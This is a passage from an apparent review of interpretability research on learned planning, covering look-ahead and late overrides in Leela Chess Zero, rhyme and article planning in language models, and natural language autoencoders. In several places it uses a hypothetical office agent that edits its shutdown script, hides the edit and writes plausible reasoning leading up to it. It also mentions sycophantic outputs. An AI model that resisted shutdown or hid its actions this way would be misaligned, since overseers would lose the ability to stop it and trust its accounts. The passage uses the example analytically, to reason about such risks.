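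The claim to have found an agentic learned optimiser is fair if the objective can be as simple as getting boxes onto targets. It is weaker if the optimiser must rank plans by their value, as the 2024 study required. The later paper found something else that partly serves the same function as those values, but the earlier failure to find the values themselves still stands. The later paper's step-cost result confirms that the network doesn't rank successful routes by the reward they would bring.

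## A chess network that looks ahead and sometimes overrides what it finds

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source chess program, the strongest of those built around a neural network. It normally plans with a search that programmers wrote. The search tries out sequences of moves, uses the network to rate the positions they lead to, and plays the move it has explored most. It uses the network's two main outputs, a policy head that gives every legal move a probability and a value head that estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss.

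The policy head can also play on its own, by choosing its most probable move after a single pass through the network, with nothing outside the network examining later positions. A bot that plays this way has reached a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess, below those of the best human players but far above those of most amateurs. Its strength might come from recognising patterns, such as a square from which a knight attacks two pieces at once, or from working out inside the network what will happen after a move.

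Leela's training could produce either internal lookahead or a very large stock of patterns. It adjusts the policy head to predict how often the search visits each move, which rewards the network for reaching the search's conclusions without running the search. Any lookahead has to happen in one pass through the network's 15 layers, whereas the Sokoban network could build up its plan over several time steps.

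### One set of activations for every square

Leela's network is a transformer with roughly 100 million weights. It has a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares, just as a language model has one for each word or piece of a word. Attention heads move information between the squares. At the end, the policy head scores an ordinary move using only the activations of the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on.

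Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, guessed that the network stores future moves in the same way. If so, information about a rook move to h4 two turns from now should be stored in the activations on h4. An experimenter can test this by changing those activations and leaving the other 63 squares alone. Researchers who study language models rarely have such a specific prediction about where to look.

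The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a known best line for both players. Each player's turn counts as one move, so the solver makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second. To find puzzles that simple patterns probably wouldn't solve, the researchers used a much weaker Leela network with 390,000 weights. They discarded every puzzle in which this network gave any of the solver's moves a probability above 10%. Of the rest, they kept only those in which the full network gave each of the solver's moves at least 50% and the weak network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%. This left about 22,500 puzzles.

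The weak network also helped choose the second version of each position that activation patching needs. The researchers tried a few hundred small changes per puzzle, such as adding or removing a pawn, and looked for one that made the full network stop choosing the winning move but hardly affected the weak network. Such a change should affect a calculation of later moves much more than it affects the recognition of simple patterns.

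### The knight on g6

In one of the puzzles, White wins by moving a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. Anyone who looked only one move ahead would think White had given away a knight.

The altered version of this puzzle differs from the original on one square, h6. Jenner and colleagues ran the network on the original, replacing the activations on one square at a time with those from the altered version. In an early layer, replacing the activations on h6 had the largest effect. In a middle layer, the largest effect came from replacing those on h4, where the rook will land two turns later, although the two boards are identical there. In a late layer, it came from replacing those on g6, where the knight lands.

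The same sequence appeared on average across all the puzzles. The researchers measured each effect by the fall in the log-odds of the correct move:

log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Here *p* is the move's probability. In layer 10, patching the square of the third move lowered the log-odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, the team took the largest effect in each puzzle among the other squares, excluding the altered square and the first move's square. That effect averaged 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to 37%. This comparison is demanding because it uses the most important of 61 squares in each puzzle.

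For the rook's future move to affect the knight's present one, information has to get from h4 to g6. One attention head in layer 12 seems to carry it. The head has 4,096 weights, one for each pair of squares, and each weight sets how much information passes from one square to the other. Jenner and colleagues zeroed only the weight from the third move's square to the first move's square. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the log-odds by over 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Zeroing the other 4,095 weights together had much less effect. The fall was smaller than 1.5 in most puzzles, so this can't be the only way the network solves them.

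Other heads follow the way particular pieces move. Of the network's 360 heads, the researchers found 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. They suspected the network uses them partly to work out what a piece could do from a square it hasn't reached yet. To test this in puzzles with more than three moves, they stopped information from leaving the third move's square through the heads for the piece that makes that move. The log-odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. This looks like part of a transition model, as the Sokoban network's kernels did, but nobody has traced it in Leela's weights in as much detail.

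The team also trained a probe to read where the third move lands, given the square of the first move. After layer 12, it was right 92% of the time. The same kind of probe was right only 15% of the time on a copy of the network with random weights, so the probe wasn't solving the puzzles by itself.

### Which positions the evidence covers

Jenner and colleagues reasonably kept only puzzles that the network solves, because when it fails, nobody knows which line to look for in its activations. But studying only solved puzzles can't show how often the network looks ahead correctly and then plays a different move.

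The filters also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece there. Most of the effects were weaker in the other 17%, where zeroing the one weight in layer 12 even did less than zeroing the remaining 4,095. So the evidence is strongest for tactics in which the solver gives up a piece and the opponent takes it.

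The researchers don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position. They also didn't test whether the network compares several lines of play, as a planner choosing between outcomes would have to.

### Further ahead and along two lines

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) repeated the experiments on lines of up to seven moves, four by the solver and three by the opponent. The probes became less accurate for later moves. For the seventh, they were only slightly more accurate than probes on a random network, and patching that move's square usually had a small effect. Cruz concludes that seven moves is about as far as the network can look ahead.

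The heads seem to be specialised. The head that carries information from h4 to g6 matters most when the opponent captures on the square of the first move and when the line ends in checkmate. Another head in the same layer matters more when the line doesn't end in checkmate. But the first head also responds when the same arrangement of squares comes up later in a line, such as at the third, fourth and fifth moves. This suggests that the network can reuse the same step at different depths, which is more general than storing a response to each position.

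Cruz also looked for puzzles with two plausible lines. The network had to give each first move a probability of at least 30% and predict each line's continuation with fairly high confidence. Only 609 of more than 4 million puzzles met all the conditions. Patching the third move's square in one line often made the network more likely to start the other line, so Cruz concludes that it considers several lines at once.

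But the probabilities of all the moves have to add up to 100%, so anything that makes one of two leading moves less likely will tend to make the other more likely, whether or not the network compares them. The result is good evidence that future squares matter in both lines, but weaker evidence that the network judges which line ends better. Cruz says the experiments can't settle whether the network truly plans or uses sophisticated pattern matching.

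### Reading the move before the last layer

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied puzzles that the same network gets wrong in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. They used the logit lens, a method the blogger nostalgebraist introduced for language models in 2020, which shows what a network would answer if it stopped early. The researcher takes the activations after a middle layer, leaves out what the later layers would add, and passes them to the part that produces the output. Leela rescales its activations within every layer, so Sandmann and colleagues kept the later rescaling steps and set the rest of those layers' contributions to zero.

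The early answers are recognisable chess, but mostly poor. In a tournament between the layers, which are numbered 0 to 14, the answers after layer 5 earned a rating of 993, rising to 1,117 after layer 11 and 1,670 after layer 13. The complete network reached 2,268. In one puzzle, the early layers favoured captures, layer 9 a queen check, and layer 12 a quiet rook move. The final output gave the correct move, a knight sacrifice, a probability of 87.5%.

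In other puzzles, the correct move ranks first in some earlier layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using filters similar to those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 puzzles that the network solves. They also required that the network find the rest of the winning line when given the first move. Forgotten puzzles also occur with four other Leela networks.

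In one forgotten puzzle, the player can take a piece on f1 with the queen, giving check, and force checkmate on the following turn. The table shows the logit lens probabilities for this move and two losing ones.

| After layer | Queen takes on f1 (wins) | Queen takes on h2 (loses) | Queen to c8 (loses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.7% | 23.8% | 0.02% |
| 11 | 60.3% | 23.3% | 0.06% |
| 12 | 88.3% | 3.3% | 0.07% |
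| 13 | 30.6% | 3.1% | 2.4% |
| 14 (the output) | 5.8% | 0.2% | 37.0% |

The winning move already ranks first after layer 0, but that layer is very unlikely to have calculated a checkmate. Its four most probable moves, which share 98% of the probability, are all queen captures, and one of them happens to be right. The change at layer 12 is more interesting, because the winning capture becomes much more probable than the losing ones. Layer 12 also contains the head that carries information back from the third move. Two layers later, the network switches to retreating its queen to c8, which loses.

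### Whether the look-ahead had failed

The network still seems to look ahead in the puzzles whose solutions it forgets. Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' experiments on these puzzles and found much the same pattern, with somewhat smaller effects. The square of the third move was unusually important in the middle layers, and probes could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In the f1 puzzle, zeroing the single weight in layer 12 reduced the winning move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. The look-ahead therefore still supported the right move at the output, but too weakly for the network to choose it.

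A correct answer in an earlier layer may have nothing to do with look-ahead, as the capture after layer 0 shows. To estimate how often look-ahead is involved, the researchers took 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching had shown signs of look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first after layer 13. Zeroing the single weight removed the correct move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they zeroed the head's other 4,095 weights. Zeroing both the single weight and the corresponding weight in a layer 13 head removed it in 44.4%.

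These are lower bounds, because the information may take other routes. They show that the network often finds a solution by looking ahead and then overrides it, but not that it does so in all 8,648 puzzles. An earlier layer may have solved some of them through a bias toward captures.

### What the value head predicts

The value head is another way to check whether the network can recognise the right move. Sandmann and colleagues ran it on the positions after the correct move and after the move the network had chosen. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, it gave the player a better chance of winning after the correct move. In the f1 puzzle, it put the chance of winning at 99.8% after the queen takes on f1 and 0.3% after the queen goes to c8.

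These estimates are easy to overinterpret because they come from playing each move and running the network again on the new board. At the original position, the value head also fails to detect the win. Its average estimate of the chance of winning is 21.6% there and rises to 75.6% after the correct move.

The low first estimate makes sense if the value head predicts how the game will go given the moves the network is likely to play. A consistent estimate of that kind obeys this equation:

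*V*(position) = Σ *P*(move) × *V*(position after the move)

Here *V* is the chance of winning, *P* is the policy head's probability, and the sum covers all legal moves. Suppose the network gives a winning move a probability of 10% and a losing move 90%, and the chances of winning after them are 100% and 0%. The position is then worth 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 0% = 10%, even though perfect play would win. Sandmann and colleagues calculated the right-hand side for the forgotten puzzles and got an average of 23.0%, close to the value head's 21.6%.

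So the network estimates how good a position is, but in a single pass the policy head can't apply that estimate to the boards that each move would produce. Leela's outside search applies it to those boards. The full program solved 53.7% of the forgotten puzzles when the search could examine 8 positions, and 99.1% when it could examine 2,048.

### A late preference for safe moves

In a general collection of 10,000 puzzles, 57% of the forgotten puzzles involved a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the solved ones. In the larger set of forgotten puzzles, the network replaced the solution with a quiet move (one with no capture or check) 68.3% of the time. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers were applying a learned preference for safe play.

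To measure such preferences, they borrowed scores for things like king safety and threats from Stockfish 8, an older chess program whose scoring rules people wrote by hand. For each layer, they calculated how much its choice of moves would change a score on average:

preference = Σ *P*(move) × (score after the move − score before it)

Suppose a quiet move raises the king's safety by 10 points and a sacrifice lowers it by 40. If a layer gives the quiet move 80% and the sacrifice 20%, its preference is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 0. At 95% and 5%, the preference rises to 7.5. In 10,000 positions from ordinary computer games, the late layers shifted toward safety for the player's own king and fewer threats from the opponent, and put less weight on attacking.

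The researchers then used steering to test whether this preference causes the forgetting. They calculated which direction in the activations would change each preference fastest, again using positions from ordinary games. The best result came from steering at layer 13, just before the output, to make the network less sensitive to the opponent's threats. The network then solved about 92.4% of the general collection, up from 88.6%. It solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. With the same setting, it solved 71.7% of the separate set of forgotten puzzles.

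A preference for safe moves seems to be a large part of the explanation. Pushing the activations in random directions helped far less. Steering as early as layer 2 also worked well, but about three quarters of the resulting gain for the correct move appeared only in the final layer, where the override is concentrated. This fits the idea that steering weakens the override more than it improves the earlier calculation.

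But steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so it does more than bring back lost answers. The solution to a forgotten puzzle nearly always begins with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so anything that made the network favor such moves would probably help. Sandmann and colleagues tested whether their scores merely detected such moves. Scores that distinguished them better did tend to work better for steering, but three of the four safety-related scores worked better than this could explain. The researchers haven't identified the mechanism that produces the preference, and they ran their causal experiments on only one network.

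When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces Leela's training targets on the forgotten puzzles, it put 93.1% of its visits on the correct move, so the training targets would have favored the right answer. They think such positions were probably too rare in training to correct the preference. In ordinary chess, giving up a queen is usually a blunder, and the last layer does far more good than harm. Without it, the network would miss 23.3% of the puzzles it now solves, and its tournament rating would be about 600 points lower.

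### What decides the move

One of Bush and colleagues' conditions for planning is that plans influence behaviour. Leela's forgotten puzzles show that this condition can hold even when the network plays a different move from the one its look-ahead found. In the f1 puzzle, look-ahead makes the winning move nearly six times as likely as it would be without the weight in layer 12, but the network still moves its queen to c8. An experimenter who measured only changes in log-odds would find similar effects in the puzzles the network solves and the ones it forgets. To learn whether look-ahead decides the move, the experimenter also has to count how often the network plays the move its look-ahead favours, especially where a habit would favour a different one.

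The same caution would apply to the office agent. Suppose researchers found a part of it that predicts someone will restore the shutdown script, and confirmed that this part makes the agent more likely to hide its edit. A later layer might still favour leaving the edit in plain view because most edits in training were visible. If the agent didn't hide the edit, that wouldn't prove it couldn't foresee the restoration, and a small change in circumstances might be enough to make it hide the edit. Sandmann and colleagues cite reports of language models in which a middle layer has the right answer but the output follows false examples in the prompt or a tendency to agree with the user. Leela's search can correct many of its network's overrides, but a model that acts without a search lacks this safeguard.

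It is also unclear whether Leela's caution is a value or a heuristic. Making threats count for less resembles changing the worth of an outcome at the lever machine, but the Stockfish scores describe the board immediately after a move. The steering may therefore only make the network more willing to play risky-looking moves, without changing how it judges the positions it foresees. A better test would use two lines that look equally safe after the first move and differ in danger only after the third. If steering changed the network's choice between them, that would be evidence that the network applies its caution to predicted outcomes.

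## Rhymes and other words that language models choose in advance

Looking ahead helps win chess games, so it is unsurprising that a chess network learns to do it. It is less obvious why a language model would, because the first and longest stage of its training rewards it only for predicting the next token, which it can often do well without representing any later words.

Rhyming poetry is a good place to look for planning, because the last word of a line has to rhyme with the line before and make sense in its own line. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have written sensible words until the line was nearly over before choosing a rhyme, or it could have chosen "rabbit" first and written a line that leads there.

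The researchers traced the word "rabbit" back through their copy of the model, as they had done for Haiku's addition. They had expected Haiku to improvise the rhyme, but the trace led to the line break after "grab it", before Haiku had written any of the second line. At the line break, features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", and these raised the score of "rabbit" at the end of the second line.

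Experiments on the original model agreed with the trace. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the edit changed the middle of the line as well as its last word. They also found that the "rabbit" features promote features that fire before comparisons, which helps to explain why Haiku wrote "like a" in the middle of the unedited line. In another test, they suppressed both candidates and added a feature for "green", taken from a different poem. This changed the last word when they did it at the line break but had no effect at other tokens.

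They then added "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and Haiku ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases. Haiku originally followed "The silver moon casts its gentle light" with "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which doesn't rhyme but reads naturally.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they studied. Claude Haiku may not always choose the word in advance, or their tool may have missed some features. Haiku is a closed model, so researchers outside Anthropic couldn't repeat the experiment on it.

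### Turning activations into English

In May 2026 a team at Anthropic returned to the couplet with a new tool. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer, receives the activations from a single layer at a single token and describes them in a few short paragraphs of English. The other, the reconstructor, receives only this description and tries to rebuild the activations. Training adjusts both models to reduce the error:

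error = average of |**a** − *R*(*V*(**a**))|²

Here **a** is the list of activations, *V*(**a**) is the verbalizer's description and *R* turns the description back into numbers. To judge the result, the team compares this error with that of a reconstructor that ignores the description and always answers with the average activations, **m**:

variance explained = 1 − error / (average of |**a** − **m**|²)

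If always predicting the average activation gives an error of 0.5 and the trained pair gives 0.15, the description accounts for 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7 of the variance. The real autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8, so even a good description leaves out at least a fifth of the variance in the activations.

The formula doesn't require the description to be true or even in English. An untrained verbalizer produces nonsensical text because it is a copy of the model, which has never received its own middle-layer activations as input. The team therefore first trained the verbalizer and the reconstructor on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text leading up to each token, which brought the variance explained to 0.3 or 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it further by rewarding the verbalizer for descriptions that the reconstructor could use.

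The two models might have developed a private code, in which the choice of words carried information that a human reader would miss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructor did only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

### What the descriptions get wrong

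The descriptions also contain made-up details, which the team calls confabulations. One description of the carrot poem mentions an earlier line, "Here is a verse that's short and sweet", that isn't in the prompt. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims about the general theme are right more often than claims about details, and a claim that recurs in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim tends to hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect varies too much to test any single claim.

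Researchers can check such claims against the text the model was reading, but they can't do this for claims about what the model is about to write or why, which are the claims that matter for planning.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) go further in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, arguing on philosophical grounds that a successful reconstruction shows only that the description was enough to pick out the activations. Similarly, two friends can meet at "the church with the green roof" even if the building is a library, as long as nothing else nearby has a green roof. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) makes the related criticism that users of these autoencoders need to know which claims in a description to believe, but rely mainly on the reconstruction score, which applies to the whole description.

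More training doesn't reliably reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as training went on. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that descriptions from open models became more useful for predicting behaviour but included more unsupported details. Chen's alternative training method, which models the whole range of activations that a description could fit, limits this increase. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) extended the method to use activations from several layers and tokens, and also reduced the number of false claims. But they found that long training can make descriptions worse for some kinds of auditing, which is what Anthropic mainly uses them for.

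### From rabbit to mouse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the carrot line to Claude Opus 4.6, a much newer model than Haiku. The verbalizer's description of the model's activations at the line break repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. By itself, this is weak evidence of a plan. The verbalizer started as a copy of Opus 4.6, so it might have inferred the rabbit even if the activations conveyed only a carrot and the need for a rhyme with "grab it". The researchers acknowledge that a verbalizer could make inferences that go beyond the activations.

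They therefore tested the description by editing it. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and had the reconstructor turn both the original and the edited text into activations. They used the difference between the two as a steering direction, which they added only at the line break. When the steering was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

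The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". When the researchers instead replaced the activations at the line break with the ones rebuilt from the edited text, Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme. In Haiku, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse" when made at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planned word. The researchers suggest that Opus 4.6 may store its plan at a different layer or spread it over several tokens, or that the reconstruction may be too inexact.

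They also point out that the edited description contains the word "mouse", so the push may just make "mouse" more likely wherever it would fit. The new line also keeps "His hunger was like a" from the old one. The experiment is reasonable evidence that Opus 4.6 represents an ending at the line break, but weaker evidence that this ending shapes the rest of the line.

### A word that shapes the words before it

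Emmanuel Ameisen, who worked on the Haiku study, and Michael Hanna turned this distinction into a definition in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026). By their definition, a model plans for a word only if it has an internal representation of that word that causes the model both to write the word later (forward planning) and to write earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning).

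In their example, a model that writes "The capital of Texas is Austin" meets only half of this definition. The model might represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation might stop it from writing "Austin". But it would write "is" whatever the capital was called, so representing "Austin" early doesn't influence the word before it.

The choice between "a" and "an" is the smallest case in which a later word does matter. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". A model that is going to write "accountant" has to write "an" first, and only the prompt's meaning indicates this. Of their 458 prompts, 105 called for "an". The two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights, always chose "a". The model with 14 billion weights got more than 80% of the "an" cases right.

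In that model, features for "accountant" are active at the word "is", before it has written the article. They activate other features that promote "an". Hanna and Ameisen tested these links in three ways:

- They set the features for the planned word to zero in cases the model had got right. The correct article became less likely, but only where it was "an". The model seems to write "a" by default and to need the planned word only when it has to depart from that.
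- They multiplied the same features by five in cases the model had got wrong. This made "an" much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion weights, which often fail on their own. Multiplying randomly chosen features did not help.
- They repeated both edits while holding all the model's other features at their usual values.

The last test checks whether the "accountant" feature raises the score of "an" only directly, which could happen just because the two words often occur together. Every feature adds something directly to the scores of the possible next words. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that boosting the feature raises the score of "an" by 2 points, 0.3 directly and 1.7 through later features that promote "an". Freezing the later features leaves only the 0.3. In the experiment, freezing them made the effects much weaker, and the boost then did harm as often as good. So the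 planned word works mainly through an intermediate step that selects the article.

The model may write "an" before "accountant" only because "an accountant" is so common that it treats the phrase as a single long word. Hanna and Ameisen address this with a task whose answer, "is 1", is not a stock phrase. The model reads that there were five dogs and four left, then has to continue after "Now there". It should write "is", because one dog remains. Larger models did this. Smaller ones tended to write "are" and then correctly gave the number as 1, so they could work out the answer but didn't use it to choose the verb.

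Models seem to learn these abilities separately for each task. In Spanish, where the model has to choose between "el" and "la" before a noun, Qwen-3 models had far fewer features for the planned noun, and none got more than 60% of the "la" cases right. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models don't have a single planning mechanism for all tasks, and that they learn to plan sooner for common ones.

### Rhyming without planning the line

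Rhyming a couplet requires planning further ahead than choosing between "a" and "an", but Qwen-3 models mostly write couplets without such a plan. Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 first lines, and the 14-billion-parameter model found an exact rhyme for about 60% of them. The larger models' circuits show little sign of a plan at the start of the second line. Near the end of that line, features for "almost the end of a line of poetry" become active and direct attention back to the end of the first line, where the model picks up the sound it needs. This is close to the improvisation that Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

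To test for a plan, the researchers intervened at the end of the first line, suppressing the features for the original rhyme and boosting those for another. The larger models then switched to the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, which meets the researchers' definition of forward planning. The words in the middle of the second line also changed, which might look like backward planning.

They checked whether the changed words prepared for the new rhyme. They removed the last word from the original line and the changed line, then had the model complete each while they steered it towards the new rhyme. If the changed words led up to that rhyme, the model should have produced it more often after the changed line. It produced the rhyme about equally often after both, so the steering had changed the line without making it lead any better to the new rhyme.

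There were hints of more local planning, within a single phrase. In a minority of couplets, the 14-billion-weight model had a feature for a specific upcoming word, such as "night", while it was writing a phrase such as "in the night". Boosting such features while the model wrote ordinary children's stories sometimes produced a fitting phrase. But even in this model, only about 10% of the stories contained the word, stayed coherent and adapted the words before it.

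Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for a plan at the line break in three families of open models, with up to 70 billion weights. Probes could read the coming rhyme there in the largest model of each family. Ma and Rui then used activation patching to find out whether the models use this information. They took activations from a prompt whose first line ended differently, for instance in "fear" instead of "fright", and counted how often the second line took the other rhyme. The table shows the results of patching every layer at one token:

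| Model | Patched at the last word of the first line | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B moves rhyme information to the line break and uses it there. In its early layers, the last word of the first line controls the rhyme, and from around layer 30 the line break does. Five attention heads move most of this information from the word to the line break. The other models continue to rely on the last word of the first line, although a probe at the line break would have suggested that they use the line break too.

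These results rest on only five pairs of prompts, with twenty versions of the second line for each. Ma and Rui measured only the rhyme, not whether the rest of the line led up to it, so Gemma-3-27B may still not meet Hanna and Ameisen's definition.

### Plans in code

A small model can improvise a poem and still plan in other tasks. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) used a test much like Hanna and Ameisen's. A feature counts as planning if it represents a future token and suppressing it early removes that token from the text and changes both the next token and at least one token in between. They gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion weights. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and none of its features passed the test. Features for "habit" affected the output only at the end of the line.

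The same model sometimes plans when it writes computer programs. One task was to compute the *n*th tetrahedral number, the number of balls in a triangular pyramid with *n* layers. The formula is *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/6. When the model was about to write the opening bracket of this formula, a feature for the later "2" was already active. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model wrote a different program without the formula, and it failed the task's tests.

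The researchers examined 60 programming tasks that the model could solve. Their method found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and left the other 36 unclassified. Sometimes this was because an edit had turned the output into nonsense, which could mean that the edit had removed a plan or just broken the model.

They then tried the 24 classified tasks on the base version of the model, which hadn't yet been trained to follow instructions. It solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. On the tetrahedral numbers task, it had features for the correct "2" and for a minus sign that belonged to a wrong formula. When they suppressed the minus sign, the model gave the right answer. The later training therefore seems to have improved how the model chose between targets it already had.

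### Information about the future that a model may not use

Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) accept much weaker evidence. In *Parascopes*, they count a model as planning a paragraph if information about the paragraph can be read from the model's activations before it starts writing. They took the activations of Llama-3.2-3B at the break between two paragraphs and put them into an otherwise empty prompt, so the model had to continue from those activations alone. They also trained a simple map from the activations to a summary of the coming paragraph's meaning.

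The two methods scored 0.43 and 0.55 for similarity to the real next paragraph, compared with 0.20 for a model that had no information and 0.50 for one that had seen the paragraph's first five tokens. So the activations gave about as much information about the next paragraph as its first five tokens did. An attempt to read an outline of the whole document recovered little beyond its general subject. In Gemma-2-9B, information about the next paragraph hardly appeared before the paragraph break, which suggests that the model turns to a new topic only when it reaches the break.

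Pochinkov and colleagues leave open whether the models use this information. Hanna and Ameisen describe an experiment in which models apparently did not use it. They asked models to continue a children's story with a sentence introducing a new animal. In some models, a probe at the end of the prompt could predict fairly well which of four common animals would appear. They then replaced all the activations at that point with those from another story. The other story's animal appeared less than 10% of the time, and in most cases the animal didn't change.

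A probe can succeed here even if the model has not yet chosen an animal, because the story makes some animals more likely than others. The model may choose a fox only after it has written "a small, curious", which would fit a kitten equally well.

### Why the verdicts differ

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) make the broadest claim. In *What's the plan?*, they call this kind of planning "a universal mechanism" and report it in all 23 open models they tested, from 1 billion weights up. The 23 included Qwen3 models, in which Hanna and Ameisen found little planning of couplets and Ma and Rui found no use of the line break.

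Maar and colleagues averaged a model's activations over many first lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and used the difference to steer the model at a single token. One model had followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards the "light" rhyme, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". To check whether the words in a line lead up to its rhyme, they removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had each model fill in the ending. Every model chose a word from the right rhyme family more often than chance.

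Much of the disagreement comes from where they steered. For each model, they used whichever position worked best, which could be the last word of the first line. Altering that word's activations is like changing the word on the page, so it will change the rhyme even if the model improvises and looks back at the word only when it needs a rhyme. The line break has no sound of its own, so if an edit there changes the rhyme, that is much better evidence that the model has already worked out something about the ending.

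The fill-in test looks at the middle of the line, but its results also have a simpler explanation. A first line about a bird's wing makes the next line likely to be about birds, and a line about birds is likely to end in "sing" whether or not the model chose that word early. Maar and colleagues partly address this by repeating the test on steered lines, where the first line stays the same. But they only require the test to do better than chance, which is weaker than Hanna and Ameisen's requirement that the steered line make the new rhyme easier to reach than the original line did.

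| Study | What counts as planning | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Pochinkov and colleagues | Someone can read the coming text from the activations | About five tokens' worth in a 3-billion-weight model |
| Maar and colleagues | Steering changes the ending, and lines lead to their rhymes more often than chance | All 23 models |
| Ma and Rui | Patching the line break changes the rhyme | Only Gemma-3-27B |
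| Nainani and colleagues | Suppressing a feature for a later token changes the tokens before it as well | Not in the carrot poem, but in 13 of 60 programming tasks |
| Hanna and Ameisen | The planned word causes itself and the words that prepare for it | "An accountant" in larger models, but seldom whole lines |

The models also differ. The two teams gave Haiku and Gemma-2-2B the same carrot line and applied similar tests, so the contrast between those results probably reflects the models. Size isn't the whole explanation, since Llama-3.1-70B doesn't use the line break and the much smaller Gemma-3-27B does. Nobody has explained why Gemma-3-27B is different.

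Hanna and Ameisen suggest that how far ahead a model plans depends on how it was trained. When a model learns to predict existing text, a wrong prediction does little harm to later ones, because training supplies the correct word before the model predicts the next. If it wrongly predicts "a", it is still given "an" before it has to predict "accountant". In reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from its own mistakes, so it benefits more from preparing for later words. Developers now use a great deal of reinforcement learning on their largest models, so those models may plan further ahead than Qwen-3 does.

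### Choosing a word and judging an outcome

The best of this evidence, from Haiku's couplet and "an accountant", shows that a language model can represent a word it hasn't written yet and choose the words before it to fit. So the model forms a very short plan, which influences what it does. None of these experiments tested Bush and colleagues' other condition, that the system evaluates its plans.

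Haiku had two candidates at the line break, "rabbit" and "habit", and wrote towards one of them. It might have compared the lines that each would lead to, or the carrot in the first line could have made "rabbit" the stronger association without any comparison. Suppressing "rabbit" would lead Haiku to choose "habit" in either case, so that result doesn't show whether it compared the lines. Haiku could also write "like a" before an animal because it has learned which phrases go before which words, without predicting how the finished line will read.

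An experiment on values would have to change how highly the model rates a rhyming line about a rabbit, without changing its representation of rabbits or of what rhymes with "grab it". If the model then chose "habit", and made similar changes in poems about other animals, that would suggest that it had evaluated the possible endings. Researchers would first have to find where the model represents how good an option is.

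Even when values play no part, choosing an ending in advance affects how far we can trust the text a model writes leading up to it. Maar and colleagues point to earlier findings that models nudged towards a wrong answer often write reasoning that supports it. The office agent could do the same. If "edit the script" is already active when the agent reads the shutdown notice, it may write several sensible sentences about unfinished files that lead up to the edit. Those sentences would be planned in Hanna and Ameisen's sense, even though the decision to edit the script came only from habit.

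## A language-model agent finding its way across a grid

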